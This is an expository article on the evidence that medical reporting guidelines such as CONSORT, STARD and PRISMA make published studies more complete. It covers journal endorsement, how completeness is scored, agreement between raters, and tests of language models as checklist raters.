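# Do reporting guidelines make published studies more complete? The evidence, and what it predicts for AI evaluation checklists

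## What reporting guidelines are and how they are meant to work

A reporting guideline is a published list of the minimum information that authors should give when they write up a particular type of study, such as a randomised trial, a systematic review or an animal experiment. Most come from medicine, where researchers and journal editors began writing them in the 1990s. They are meant to ensure that a reader can find out what the investigators did. Researchers have spent more than twenty years testing whether they achieve this.

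Randomised trials show why reporting guidelines were thought necessary. In these trials, investigators assign patients to treatments by chance and compare how the groups fare. Because chance decides the assignment, a difference too large for chance to explain should come from the treatment. But if the published report contains only the line "Patients were randomised" on this point, a reader cannot tell whether a computer produced the order of assignments or a doctor gave the drug to every second patient. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that some trial reports have used the word "random" for alternation, or for allocation by hospital number or date of birth, all of which staff can predict. Reports with this little detail were once normal in some fields. According to *Helping editors, peer reviewers and authors improve the clarity,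 completeness and transparency*, Hotopf and colleagues examined 122 trials of treatments for depression and found only one report with any detail about the randomisation.

Here is an invented alternative:

> A statistician who had no other role in the trial generated the allocation sequence by computer. The hospital pharmacy packed drug or placebo into identical bottles numbered in that sequence, and nurses took the next bottle only after a patient had enrolled. Patients, nurses and the doctors who assessed outcomes did not know which bottles held the drug, but the analyst did.

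That takes up a few lines of a journal page, and a reader can now check the trial's defences one at a time. The reader can also see a weakness, since the analyst knew who had received the drug. (A complete report can describe a flawed trial.)

### Four terms

Sequence generation means producing the random order for assigning patients to one group or the other. Researchers can use a computer's random-number generator or a printed table of random numbers. Alternating between the groups is not adequate, because anyone who knows the last assignment can predict the next one.

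Allocation concealment means keeping the next assignment hidden from whoever enrols patients. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo may, out of kindness, delay enrolling a very sick patient until the next assignment is the drug, and the groups then differ before treatment begins. Trialists prevent this with a central telephone or computer service, numbered identical containers, or opaque sealed envelopes. Envelopes can be tampered with, so one team, whose account Hopewell and colleagues reprint as a good example, lined them with aluminium foil to stop anyone reading them against a strong light, and filmed each one still sealed with the participant's name on it. Trials with inadequate or unclear concealment have produced larger estimates of treatment effects than trials reported to have adequate concealment.

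Blinding, which begins where allocation concealment ends, means withholding knowledge of the assigned treatment from people it might influence, including patients, the staff who treat them, the assessors who judge outcomes and the analysts. Investigators can always conceal the allocation, but they cannot always blind everyone, since a surgeon knows which operation is under way. The term "double blind" is ambiguous. In a survey about 200 trials described this way, trial authors reported 18 different combinations of blinded groups.

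Harms are the unwanted effects of a treatment, and the number a trial finds depends on how its investigators look for them. Staff who ask every patient about a fixed list of symptoms at every visit will usually record more harms than staff who wait for patients to complain. A count of adverse events therefore means little to a reader who does not know which method was used.

### The main guidelines

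Five guidelines account for much of the evidence on whether reporting improves.

- CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is for reports of randomised trials; it dates from 1996, with revisions in 2001, 2010 and 2025, the latest by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*.
- SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials) is for protocols, the plans that investigators write before a trial begins; it appeared in 2013, and Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, revised it.
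- STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is for studies of how well a medical test identifies people who have a condition; the 2003 original gave way to a 30-item list by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*.
- PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses) is for reviews that gather and assess all the studies on a question; it succeeded an older guideline called QUOROM in 2009, and Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, published the current version.
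- ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments) is for experiments on live animals; it dates from 2010, and in the second version Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues (2020), in *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0*, split its 21 items into an essential ten and a recommended remainder.

Reporting guidelines began with clinical trials. Medical editors had issued instructions to authors since the late 1970s, but these covered only format. In 1994 two separate initiatives, SORT and Asilomar, took up the reporting of trials, and they led to CONSORT in 1996. Developers in other fields then modelled their own guidelines on it. In 2006 researchers started the EQUATOR project (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research), now the EQUATOR Network, which collects guidelines and promotes their use. The network's library linked to 606 guidelines by January 2024, according to *Endorsements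 of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert, 2024).

### What a guideline contains

The checklist is the part of a reporting guideline that most people have seen. CONSORT 2025 has 30 items, up from 22 in 2001, and some have several parts. Item 17a covers who generated the random sequence and how, item 18 covers how it was concealed, item 20 covers blinding, and items 15 and 27 cover how the investigators assessed harms and what they found. Beside each item, the author writes where the information appears in the manuscript.

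Several guidelines add a flow diagram. The CONSORT diagram shows the number of participants at enrolment, allocation, follow-up and analysis, so readers can see how many people dropped out and from which group. The PRISMA diagram traces the literature search from the records the reviewers found to the studies they kept.

The checklist comes with a much longer explanatory paper, usually titled "explanation and elaboration". *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010) recommends 10,000 to 20,000 words for this paper, against about 2,000 for the guideline itself, because a bare list of demands can look dogmatic and developers have to persuade authors and editors. For each item, the CONSORT explanatory paper gives a published example of good reporting, the scientific rationale, and any evidence that the matter affects results or that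 authors tend to leave it out, almost none of which appears in the checklist itself.

Extensions adapt a guideline to a particular study design, topic or part of the paper. CONSORT has extensions for harms, abstracts, trials that assign whole groups of people, such as clinics or villages, and treatments other than drugs. The first version of the non-drug extension kept all 22 CONSORT items then in force and expanded 11 of them to cover issues that arise in treatments such as surgery.

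Developers choose the items by consensus. For CONSORT 2025, 317 people took part in a three-round online survey, and 30 experts then discussed the results for two days. Ideally, each item would be backed by a study showing that it matters, as allocation concealment was in the first CONSORT. Moher and colleagues concede that few items have such support; more often the group agrees that readers need the information to assess a study. Items therefore vary widely in how useful they are to readers, so a paper that reports two more of them may be much more informative or barely more informative.

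### From publication to changed text

A guideline has no effect on a paper by existing. The intended route has six steps:

1. The developers publish the guideline.
2. A journal endorses it.
3. Authors learn that it exists and that it applies to their study.
4. They fill in the checklist.
5. Someone at the journal verifies the checklist against the manuscript and asks for what is missing.
6. The authors change the text.

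Any of these steps can fail. Authors can also skip some of them. For example, a trialist who learned CONSORT as a student doesn't need a reminder from a journal, and will report just as fully in one that has never endorsed it.

Few people in the field expect publishing a guideline to achieve much by itself. The EQUATOR Network's *Disseminating your reporting guideline* advises developers that publication alone is unlikely to change how anyone reports. Bossuyt and colleagues drew the same conclusion from twelve years of STARD, and described their revised list as a starting point for writing aids and tools for reviewers. Endorsement is also limited, because there are hundreds of guidelines and, as Shanahan, Lopes de Sousa and Marshall observe, no journal can practically endorse them all by name.

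Authors submitting to a journal may not hear of a guideline it has endorsed. Wang and colleagues read the author instructions for 559 biomedical journals from 11 publishers, looking for CONSORT, SPIRIT, PRISMA, ARRIVE and CARE, a guideline for case reports. The instructions for 149 journals mentioned none of the five. They then compared the instructions with the lists of endorsing journals on the guidelines' own websites. Of the 90 journals on the CONSORT list, 73 mentioned CONSORT in their instructions. For PRISMA the figure was 10 of 47, though some authors may have had more guidance than this suggests. Of the 37 journals that didn't mention PRISMA, 36 were published by BMC, and Wang and colleagues did not count a general pointer to the EQUATOR website as a mention.

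Many journals that name CONSORT in their instructions are also missing from the list on its website. In the same sample, 287 journals named it, more than three times as many as were on the list. Using such a list to sort journals into endorsers and non-endorsers will therefore misclassify many of them, and these errors tend to make a real difference between the groups look smaller.

Authors who hear of a guideline may still not use it. *Ideas generated from workshops and focus groups*, an appendix to a thesis on reporting guidelines, lists obstacles including not knowing which guideline fits, not having time, and believing that checking the reporting is someone else's job.

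Often nobody is responsible for checking whether a paper follows a reporting guideline. Percie du Sert and colleagues report that more than a thousand journals had endorsed ARRIVE within ten years, yet fewer than a tenth of sampled animal studies justified their sample size. They name two main causes: journal staff enforce the guideline weakly, and researchers do not understand the consequences of incomplete reporting. Peer reviewers do some of this checking, but unevenly. Wang and colleagues found that 328 of 728 published reviewers' reports in *Trials*, which publishes many protocols, mentioned SPIRIT, while 20 of 326 in *PLOS Medicine* mentioned CONSORT. The second figure is hard to interpret, since many papers in that journal are not trials and a reviewer can check a manuscript without naming the guideline.

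The last step is limited because authors can add only what they did and can still document. If nobody concealed the allocation, a checklist can at best lead the authors to report that.

### Endorsement, checklist requirement and enforcement

Much of the literature uses "endorsement" for several policies of very different strength. The definition that matters most comes from a review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, counted a journal as an endorser of CONSORT if it met any one of three conditions:

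- (a) it had published an editorial statement endorsing the checklist, the flow diagram or both;
- (b) its instructions to authors recommended or required that they follow CONSORT;
- (c) it required authors to submit a completed checklist or flow diagram with the manuscript.

A journal whose editor praised CONSORT once, years ago, counts as an endorser under (a), and a journal that returns any trial report submitted without a checklist counts as one under (c). Condition (b) covers both recommendations, which authors can ignore, and requirements. The review found somewhat fuller reporting in endorsing journals, averaged over all these policies.

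Only (c) is a checklist requirement, and it does not include enforcement, which begins when someone at the journal checks the manuscript against the guideline and asks for what is missing. *Nutrition Journal*, for example, requires a completed SPIRIT checklist with every protocol. The *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* goes further and tells authors that it will verify adherence. Turner and colleagues wanted to take enforcement into account but could not, because journals do not consistently publish their editorial procedures. They judged that endorsement had so far been a weak intervention, with journals sending authors no clear message. The EQUATOR Network's *Four possible implementation routes* states in its guidance for journals that a requirement nobody enforces is no different in kind from a simple endorsement.

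Studies of whether guidelines work therefore test different things, depending on where in the sequence they start.

| Kind of study | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Reports from before and after a guideline's publication | All six steps together, along with anything else that changed in those years |
| Journals that endorse a guideline against journals that do not | Endorsement and the steps after it, at whatever strength each journal applies them |
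| Experiments in which a journal asks authors for a checklist | Whether filling in the form changes the text when nobody verifies it |
| Experiments in which editors or trained staff check manuscripts | Verification and the revisions that follow |

If a journal starts asking for checklists and its papers don't become more complete, the same guideline may still work at a journal where an editor compares the checklist with the manuscript.

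## How completeness of reporting is measured

To find out whether a guideline changed reporting, researchers have to score each paper for completeness. Prager, Bowdridge and colleagues (2020) used the usual method in *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*. They found 74 studies of how accurately doctors diagnose patients with bedside ultrasound, published in emergency medicine, critical care and anaesthesia journals. They turned STARD's 30 items into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the paper gives the number of people who read the scans. Two reviewers independently answered the questions for every paper, then settled disagreements by discussion.

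The answers can be summarized by item or by paper. For example, 55% of the papers reported whether the investigators had enrolled patients consecutively, at random or by convenience. On average, a paper reported 19.7 of the 30 items, or 66%, but this figure depends heavily on the scoring rules.

### How the rules move the score

Four of the 30 STARD items have two parts, usually one for the test under study and one for the reference standard, the examination that settles who really has the condition. Suppose a paper meets 14 of the 26 single-part items, both parts of two others, and one part of the remaining two. Suppose also that one of the single-part items it fails to meet doesn't apply to this kind of study. Raters could give the paper any of these scores:

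| Scoring rule | Items met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for complete items only; the inapplicable item counts as unmet | 16 of 30 | 53% |
| Credit for complete items only; the inapplicable item drops out | 16 of 29 | 55% |
| Half credit for half an item; the inapplicable item counts as unmet | 17 of 30 | 57% |
| Every part counts separately; the inapplicable item counts as unmet | 20 of 34 | 59% |
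| Half credit for half an item; the inapplicable item counts as met | 18 of 30 | 60% |

Prager and colleagues used the most generous of these rules. They gave all 74 papers they assessed credit for reporting the ultrasound contrast agent, presumably because most of the investigators hadn't used one. Seven points is more than the difference the same team found between journals that endorsed STARD and those that didn't, which was 1.9 items, or about six points. The journals may also have differed in other ways.

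How strictly raters read an item can matter far more. STARD's third item is the scientific and clinical background, including the intended use and clinical role of the test. All 74 ultrasound papers met it. Virgili, Michelessi and colleagues (2017), in *STARD 2015 was reproducible in a large set of studies on glaucoma*, scored 106 studies of eye imaging, and only 10 met the item, mostly because the authors had not made clear where the test would fit in a patient's care. The item on implications for practice was met by 96% of the ultrasound papers and 32% of the eye imaging studies. According to *Diagnostic accuracy research in glaucoma is still incompletely reported*, which covers the same 106 studies, the raters gave credit for that item only if the authors discussed the consequences of false positive and false negative results. They also gave no credit for naming a funder without describing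 the funder's role. The 90-point gap on the third item must come largely from the raters, although eye specialists may also write less detailed introductions than emergency doctors.

Some items, such as "background", are vague. In the editorial *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles*, Mayo-Wilson (2025) points out that anyone can see whether a trial report gives the allocation ratio, but it is unclear what would count as a complete account of the rationale or the trial settings. Mayo-Wilson calls for objective criteria for every item in CONSORT 2025 and SPIRIT 2025.

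Most guidelines have no official scoring rules, because their developers did not design them as measuring instruments. TRIPOD, the guideline for studies of prediction models (formulas that estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition), is an exception. In *Uniformity in measuring adherence to reporting guidelines*, Heus, Damen and colleagues broke its items into single questions. The item on study setting, for instance, became three questions, about the type of setting, the number of centres and their location. Raters can answer "yes", "no", "not applicable" or, for some questions, "referenced", which means that the paper cites another publication for the information. In general, a paper meets an item only if every answer is "yes" or "not applicable". Papers that develop a model or test an existing one on new data are scored out of 30 items, and papers that do both are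 scored out of 36.

The form was still hard to apply. When three team members tested a late draft on six papers, 16 items led to disagreement or uncertainty more than once. The hardest items had phrases like "if relevant", so raters first had to decide whether the item applied. Heus and colleagues recommend recording the answer to each small question separately, so the score can be recalculated later under a different rule.

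*Methods and results of studies on reporting guideline adherence are poorly reported* (Dal Santo, Rice and colleagues, 2023) examined 148 recent studies that had scored papers against CONSORT, PRISMA, STARD or STROBE, the guideline for observational studies. Raters answered yes or no in 45% of the studies and used grades such as "partially reported" in 41%, while 13% did not state which method they used. Only 14 of the 148 explained their rules fully enough for someone else to repeat the rating, 49 gave complete results for each paper they had scored, and four did both. If completeness is 66% in one study and 50% in another, a reader therefore can't tell whether the papers or the scoring rules differed. A comparison within one study is safer, provided the same people scored both groups by the same rules.

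### Pass marks and totals

Some researchers also count the papers that meet every item. This usually produces a floor effect, where nearly all papers get the lowest possible score and can't be told apart. In *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor*, no study met all the TRIPOD items that applied to it, although individual scores ranged from 25% to 89%. *Reporting Quality of Studies Developing and Validating Melanoma Prediction Models* found the same, with scores from 29% to 78%. Reporting in either field could improve a great deal without any study meeting every item.

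A total picks up such improvements, but it treats all items as equally important. Under CONSORT 2010, authors earn one point for putting the word "randomised" in the title and one for explaining how they concealed the allocation. Weighting the items would help only if people could agree how many titles a concealment method is worth. Percentages for individual items avoid the problem, and they are the better evidence wherever a study gives them. (Some researchers go further and treat the total as a grade for the study itself, which Heus and colleagues explicitly warn against.)

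### Agreement between raters

About three quarters of the studies that Dal Santo and colleagues examined used two or more independent raters. The simplest check on their work is the share of judgements on which they agree, but two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. By convention, researchers call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

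Smidt, Rutjes and colleagues (2006), in *Reproducibility of the STARD checklist*, had the same reviewers score 32 papers twice, almost two years apart. The two rounds agreed on 85% of judgements. The papers met about half the items, so chance alone would produce roughly 50% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every paper meets an item. In each of two rounds, the reviewers found that 31 of the 32 papers discussed the clinical applicability of their findings, but the one exception was a different paper each time. The two rounds therefore matched on 30 papers, or 94%. Chance agreement is (31/32)² + (1/32)², which is also about 94%, so kappa is −0.03. A negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance, even though the rounds differed on only two papers, so it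 makes sense to look at both percent agreement and kappa.

Other disagreements were real. The reviewers first judged that 9 of the 32 papers reported how severe the patients' disease was, but two years later they counted 15. The reporting rate for this item rose from 28% to 47% even though the papers hadn't changed. A team that scores old papers one year and new papers another could mistake such a shift for the effect of a guideline. Smidt and colleagues attributed the disagreements more to unclear writing in the papers than to different readings of the items. They calculated that a single paper's total would have to change by 4.7 items out of 25 to rule out measurement error. Averages are much steadier, and the mean across all 32 papers changed by only 0.4 items. But averaging cancels out only random errors, so if a team's scoring rule is too lenient, its average will still be too high.

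Agreement between raters also depends on their expertise. Virgili and colleagues compared three junior raters with a senior one. Kappa was 0.93 for an ophthalmology resident trained in the methods of diagnostic studies, 0.70 for a glaucoma specialist with little such training, and 0.55 for a pharmacology researcher with no clinical experience. The pharmacology researcher and the senior rater agreed on only 7 of 36 papers when judging whether the paper explained how the investigators had handled missing data.

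### Language models as raters

Careful scoring by people is slow. In *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, the median paper took 19.5 minutes to score. At that rate, the study's 114 papers would take about 37 hours. Chatbots fill in a CONSORT checklist in about a minute, and several teams have checked their answers against human ratings.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence of Randomized Controlled Trial* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues), presented at the 2025 Peer Review Congress, a conference about research on journals, reported a test on trial protocols and results articles. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025) introduced CONSORT-QA, a public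 test set of abstracts. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Luo, Li and colleagues) used CONSORT-AI, which adds 11 items to CONSORT for trials in which the treatment involves an AI system.

Some of their results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. For missing items, F1 combines the share of the model's "missing" verdicts that are correct with the share of truly missing items that the model finds. It is high only if both shares are high.

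| Test | Sample | Human reference | Best result | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 100 trials, each with a protocol and a results article; 119 questions; 20 trials held back for the test | Two experts for 25 trials, one for the rest; kappa 0.94 | GPT-4o: mean F1 0.856 | F1 of 0.495 on the worst question |
| He and colleagues | 150 trials, 37 sub-items | Two methodologists per paper, a third to settle disputes | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 81% accuracy, kappa 0.28 | Missing items in general; concealment; changes to methods; interim analyses |
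| Laï-king and Paroubek | About 200 abstracts | Ratings from two earlier studies; kappa from 0.38 to 1.00, depending on the item | Mixtral-8x22B: 85% accuracy | Loosely worded criteria |
| Luo and colleagues | 41 trials, 11 items | A published review and the team's own ratings; kappa 0.65 between them | A GPT-4 version: 86.5% accuracy against the review, 81.6% against the team | Entry criteria for input data (49% across six models); algorithm version; error analysis |

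Accuracy of 80% or more is less impressive than it looks, because most items have a usual answer. In the sample of He and colleagues, a program that called every item "reported" would have been right 70% of the time. In a similar comparison by Jiang and colleagues, always giving the most common answer scored 0.764, while GPT-4o scored 0.856.

The models are weakest at finding missing items, which is the main purpose of the check. In He's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.887 for reported items, but no model scored above 0.385 for missing ones. (The published kappa may be too low. With 70% of items reported, 81% accuracy implies a kappa of at least 0.36 when all judgements are pooled, so the team perhaps averaged it in some other way.) Models often accepted a description of sequence generation as proof of allocation concealment. In one of Luo's trials, GPT-4 gave the patients' age range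 for an item on the entry criteria for input data, when the correct answer was a minimum image resolution.

One test had better results. *Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models* (Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo) tested three chatbots on 50 manuscripts as submitted to *The BMJ*. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the human reference on 93% of the items it judged. However, it gave no verdict on 12% of items, and the reference was one person's judgments.

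Some of the models' errors reflect disagreement about the scoring rules. When a trial report doesn't mention any change to the methods after the trial began, the methodologists in He's study count the item as missing, since readers can't tell whether there was a change. They marked models wrong for answering "not applicable". Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, instead faulted their model for answering "not reported" on the same item. They dropped this item and three like it from their analysis.

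Models also differ in strictness. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) gave three models the same 20 trials and instructions. ChatGPT-4o gave an average score of 81%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 55%. Nobody had scored these trials by hand, so we can't tell which model was most accurate. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones will probably find more of the gaps in reporting. But even with a better model, the guideline developers would have to decide how to score a report with no mention of a change of methods.

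The median study in Dal Santo's sample covered 52 papers, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues used a model to score 21,041 trial reports. They found that the share of CONSORT items reported rose from 27% in 1966–1990 to 57% in 2010–2024. Reviewers checked the model's judgements on 70 of the articles and found 81% correct and another 10% partly correct. Automated scoring takes little work per paper, so if it becomes reliable, a journal could rate every paper it publishes, month by month, before and after it changes its policy. Researchers could rescore a whole literature under several scoring rules to see whether a finding holds, and authors could get a list of missing items before they submit.

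Larger samples would not remove secular trends, confounding or the models' bias. Suppose one group of papers reports 60% of items and another 80%, and a model wrongly marks half of the missing items in each group as reported. It will score the groups at 80% and 90%, so the true difference of 20 points will look like 10. To correct for that, researchers would still need to score a sample from each group by hand.

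## Journals that endorse a guideline compared with journals that do not

A simple way to test a guideline is to compare papers from journals that endorse it with papers from journals that don't. Moher, Jones and Lepage (2001) were the first to do this for CONSORT. They compared trial reports in the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, which had adopted CONSORT early, with reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had not. On a 40-point scale, reports averaged 27.1 in the three adopting journals and 22.8 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

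In 2006 Plint and colleagues combined eight such evaluations in a systematic review and found that trial reports in endorsing journals were about two thirds more likely to describe sequence generation and allocation concealment. The Cochrane review that counted even one approving editorial as endorsement updates that review. Its full version, *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), covers 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials.

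The comparison of endorsing with non-endorsing journals uses 29 evaluations and includes at most about 2,500 trials for any single outcome. The total number of trials makes the evidence on endorsement look larger than it is, because more than 7,400 of them come from one study of traditional Chinese medicine, which the reviewers could use only to compare reports from before and after CONSORT's publication.

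### Endorsing against non-endorsing journals

Turner and colleagues looked at 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four questions about who was blinded, and a total score. For each item they calculated a relative risk, which is the share of reports that cover the item in endorsing journals divided by the share in other journals. For allocation concealment the relative risk was 1.81. If 30% of papers in non-endorsing journals described concealment, that would mean about 54% in endorsing journals. The actual shares were lower, at 22% and 45%. (Dividing 45 by 22 gives about 2 rather than 1.81, because the pooled figure is a weighted average of the ratios found within each evaluation.)

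Four items showed a statistically significant difference:

| Item | Endorsing journals | Other journals | Relative risk (99% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 45% | 22% | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) | 75% |
| How the sample size was determined | 61% | 35% | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) | 76% |
| Sequence generation | 57% | 40% | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) | 24% |
| Scientific background | 96% | 88% | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) | 0% |

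The total score also differed significantly. The evaluations had used different scales, so the reviewers expressed the difference in standard deviations, as 0.68 (0.38 to 0.98, I² 0%). This is about three points on the 40-point scale that Moher, Jones and Lepage used. I² is the share of the variation between evaluations beyond what chance would produce.

In the review, 25 of the 27 outcomes favoured endorsing journals. This count is weaker evidence than it seems because the outcomes are not independent, since a journal with careful authors will tend to do better on most items at once. Six of the 25 also have relative risks between 1.00 and 1.03, which is practically no difference. Some of these items had little room to improve. Authors stated the trial's objectives in 94% of reports in non-endorsing journals, so even perfect reporting in endorsing journals could give a relative risk of only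 1.06. The large gaps are in items that authors often left out, including those that readers most need to judge whether the randomisation was sound.

Results for allocation concealment varied widely between evaluations. In a study of five leading Chinese journals, 37% of reports in endorsing journals described it, compared with 4% in the others. In a study of glaucoma trials, the figures were 14% in endorsing journals and 48% in the others. Many of the groups were very small, and one evaluation had only two trials from endorsing journals. The result for sequence generation is more convincing, although the ratio is smaller. Twelve of the 14 evaluations found better reporting in endorsing journals, one found no difference, and the one that found worse reporting had only eight trials from endorsing journals.

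The result for scientific background was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers left out evaluations that did not strictly meet their definition of endorsement.

### The same journals before and after endorsement

Eleven evaluations compared reports from the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT. A journal usually keeps its prestige and most of its editorial practices over time, so this design removes much of the difference between journals. It does not remove the effect of any general improvement in reporting, which would make later papers more complete even if the journal had not endorsed CONSORT.

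| Item | Before | After | Relative risk (99% interval) | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 27% | 44% | 1.23 (0.55 to 2.74) | 6 |
| Sequence generation | 37% | 64% | 1.46 (0.88 to 2.45) | 8 |
| How the sample size was determined | 38% | 46% | 1.30 (0.71 to 2.36) | 6 |
| Numbers analysed | 38% | 76% | 1.72 (1.18 to 2.49) | 6 |
| Adverse events | 43% | 67% | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) | 3 |
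| Baseline data | 66% | 94% | 1.42 (1.24 to 1.62) | 2 |
| Additional analyses | 27% | 92% | 3.46 (2.47 to 4.84) | 1 |
| Generalisability | 55% | 98% | 1.77 (1.47 to 2.11) | 1 |

Seven outcomes improved significantly: the last five in the table, scientific background (1.04) and the total score (0.74 standard deviations). The three items with the largest gaps between endorsing and non-endorsing journals also moved in the expected direction, but their intervals were wide enough to include a decline, so these changes were not significant.

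Most of the significant results also depend on a single study. Han and colleagues' study of 442 psychiatry trials supplies about 85% or more of the weight for five of the seven outcomes. The total score comes from Moher, Jones and Lepage alone. Only the item on numbers analysed (how many participants in each group were included in each analysis) does not depend mainly on one study.

In the psychiatry trials Han studied, the share of reports describing allocation concealment rose from 14% to 45%. Over the same period, the share explaining the sample size fell from 40% to 28%, and the share describing blinding fell from 65% to 36%. Endorsing CONSORT seems unlikely to have caused those declines. Something else probably changed, perhaps the kinds of trials the journals published, and it could also have contributed to the improvements.

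The reviewers concluded that no evidence suggests endorsement makes reporting worse. One of their own results is an exception. In an evaluation of 75 eye trials, the share of reports saying whether the people giving the treatment were blinded fell from 80% to 21% after endorsement, a significant drop. One small study is not much reason for concern. (Another apparent decline, in reporting of statistical methods, is partly a slip. The analysis includes Han's study twice, the second time with its figures for blinding. Without the duplicate, the pooled ratio would be close to 1 instead of 0.86.)

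A stronger design would combine the two comparisons by subtracting the change in non-endorsing journals from the change in endorsing journals over the same years. This would account for both the stable differences between journals and the general trend. Turner and colleagues found some data of this kind but judged them too sparse to pool and left them out of the review.

### Other differences between the journals

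Editors, not researchers, decided which journals in these studies endorsed CONSORT. Editors who endorse a guideline may already care more about methods. Their journals may also attract better-funded trials with professional statisticians, which would be reported more completely in any journal. Only four of the evaluations reported adjusting for such possible confounders.

The reviewers responded to this problem by using 99% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95%. Wider intervals make it less likely that chance alone produces a significant result, but they don't reduce confounding. If endorsing journals simply have better authors, a larger sample will estimate the resulting gap more precisely without showing whether endorsement had any effect. The 2006 and 2012 reviews reached similar estimates, but this isn't very reassuring because both relied on the same kind of study and could share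 the same confounding.

*A cross-sectional study of the endorsement proportion of reporting guidelines*, which covered 1,039 Chinese medical journals, found that endorsing journals differed from the rest. The odds of endorsing CONSORT were about three times as high for journals in the Science Citation Index, a selective international database, and about twice as high for journals published in English.

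Rejection could also produce a gap between the journals, even if every paper stayed the same. Suppose authors submit 100 trial reports, 40 of which describe allocation concealment, and two journals publish 50 each. If the journals choose without regard to reporting, each publishes 20 reports that describe it. Now suppose one journal endorses CONSORT and starts rejecting poorly reported trials. Both journals still publish 50 reports, but the endorsing journal now has 30 that describe allocation concealment and the other has 10. The shares are 60% and 20%, a relative risk of 3, but the literature as a whole is no more complete than before.

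In the comparison by Moher, Jones and Lepage, the journal that did not endorse CONSORT was the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a lack of prestige or an inability to attract good trials is not a plausible explanation for its lower score. The three adopting journals had also averaged only 23.4 before CONSORT, not far above what the *New England Journal* scored afterwards. But because the comparison included only one non-endorsing journal, any peculiarity of its house style would look like an effect of not endorsing.

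Later studies have tried to separate endorsement from other characteristics of a journal. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* scored 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery against the CONSORT extension for harms. The mean score was 38% in endorsing journals and 34% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mean was 46% in the five journals with the highest impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) and 33% in the rest. This fits the idea that prestige matters more than endorsement, but the sample is small, and a journal can endorse CONSORT without mentioning the harms extension.

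*Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* reports that trials adhered to CONSORT more closely if they appeared in endorsing journals or if their authors mentioned CONSORT in the paper. When the researchers put these and other variables into one model, mentioning CONSORT still predicted adherence, but the association with endorsement became much less clear. This may mean that conscientious authors explain most of the gap between endorsing and non-endorsing journals. However, if endorsement works by getting authors to use CONSORT, adjusting for whether they mentioned it would hide part of endorsement's effect. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

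### How much endorsement there was to test

The journals in the Cochrane review had often done very little. Hopewell, Altman and colleagues (2008), in *Endorsement of the CONSORT Statement by high impact factor medical journals*, found that 38% of 165 leading journals mentioned CONSORT in their author instructions, compared with 22% in a survey by Altman a few years earlier. The wording varied between journals.

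Endorsement has spread since then, but unevenly. *The relationship between endorsing reporting guidelines or trial registration* found that half of 188 surgical journals endorsed CONSORT. *Describing the landscape of nutrition- and diet-related randomized controlled trials* cites surveys that put endorsement at 5% of cardiology journals, 14% of critical care journals, 30% of dermatology journals and 52% of oncology journals, though each survey covered a few dozen journals at most. Fewer journals require authors to follow CONSORT. Only six of the 43 journals in *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* did.

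Turner and colleagues argue that this weakness led them to underestimate how much CONSORT can improve reporting. Some authors ignore a journal's recommendation to use the checklist, and others use it in journals that never endorsed it, so the two groups of papers become more alike. Where the reviewers could not tell when a journal had endorsed CONSORT, they also tried to classify its papers in the way that would make any effect look smaller.

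Dilution of this kind could hide a large effect. Suppose half of the reports in the endorsing group came from journals that only added a line to their instructions, and that those reports had the same 22% rate for allocation concealment as reports in non-endorsing journals. The other half would then need a rate of 68% for the group to average the observed 45%. If that half came from journals that enforced CONSORT, enforcement would look very effective.

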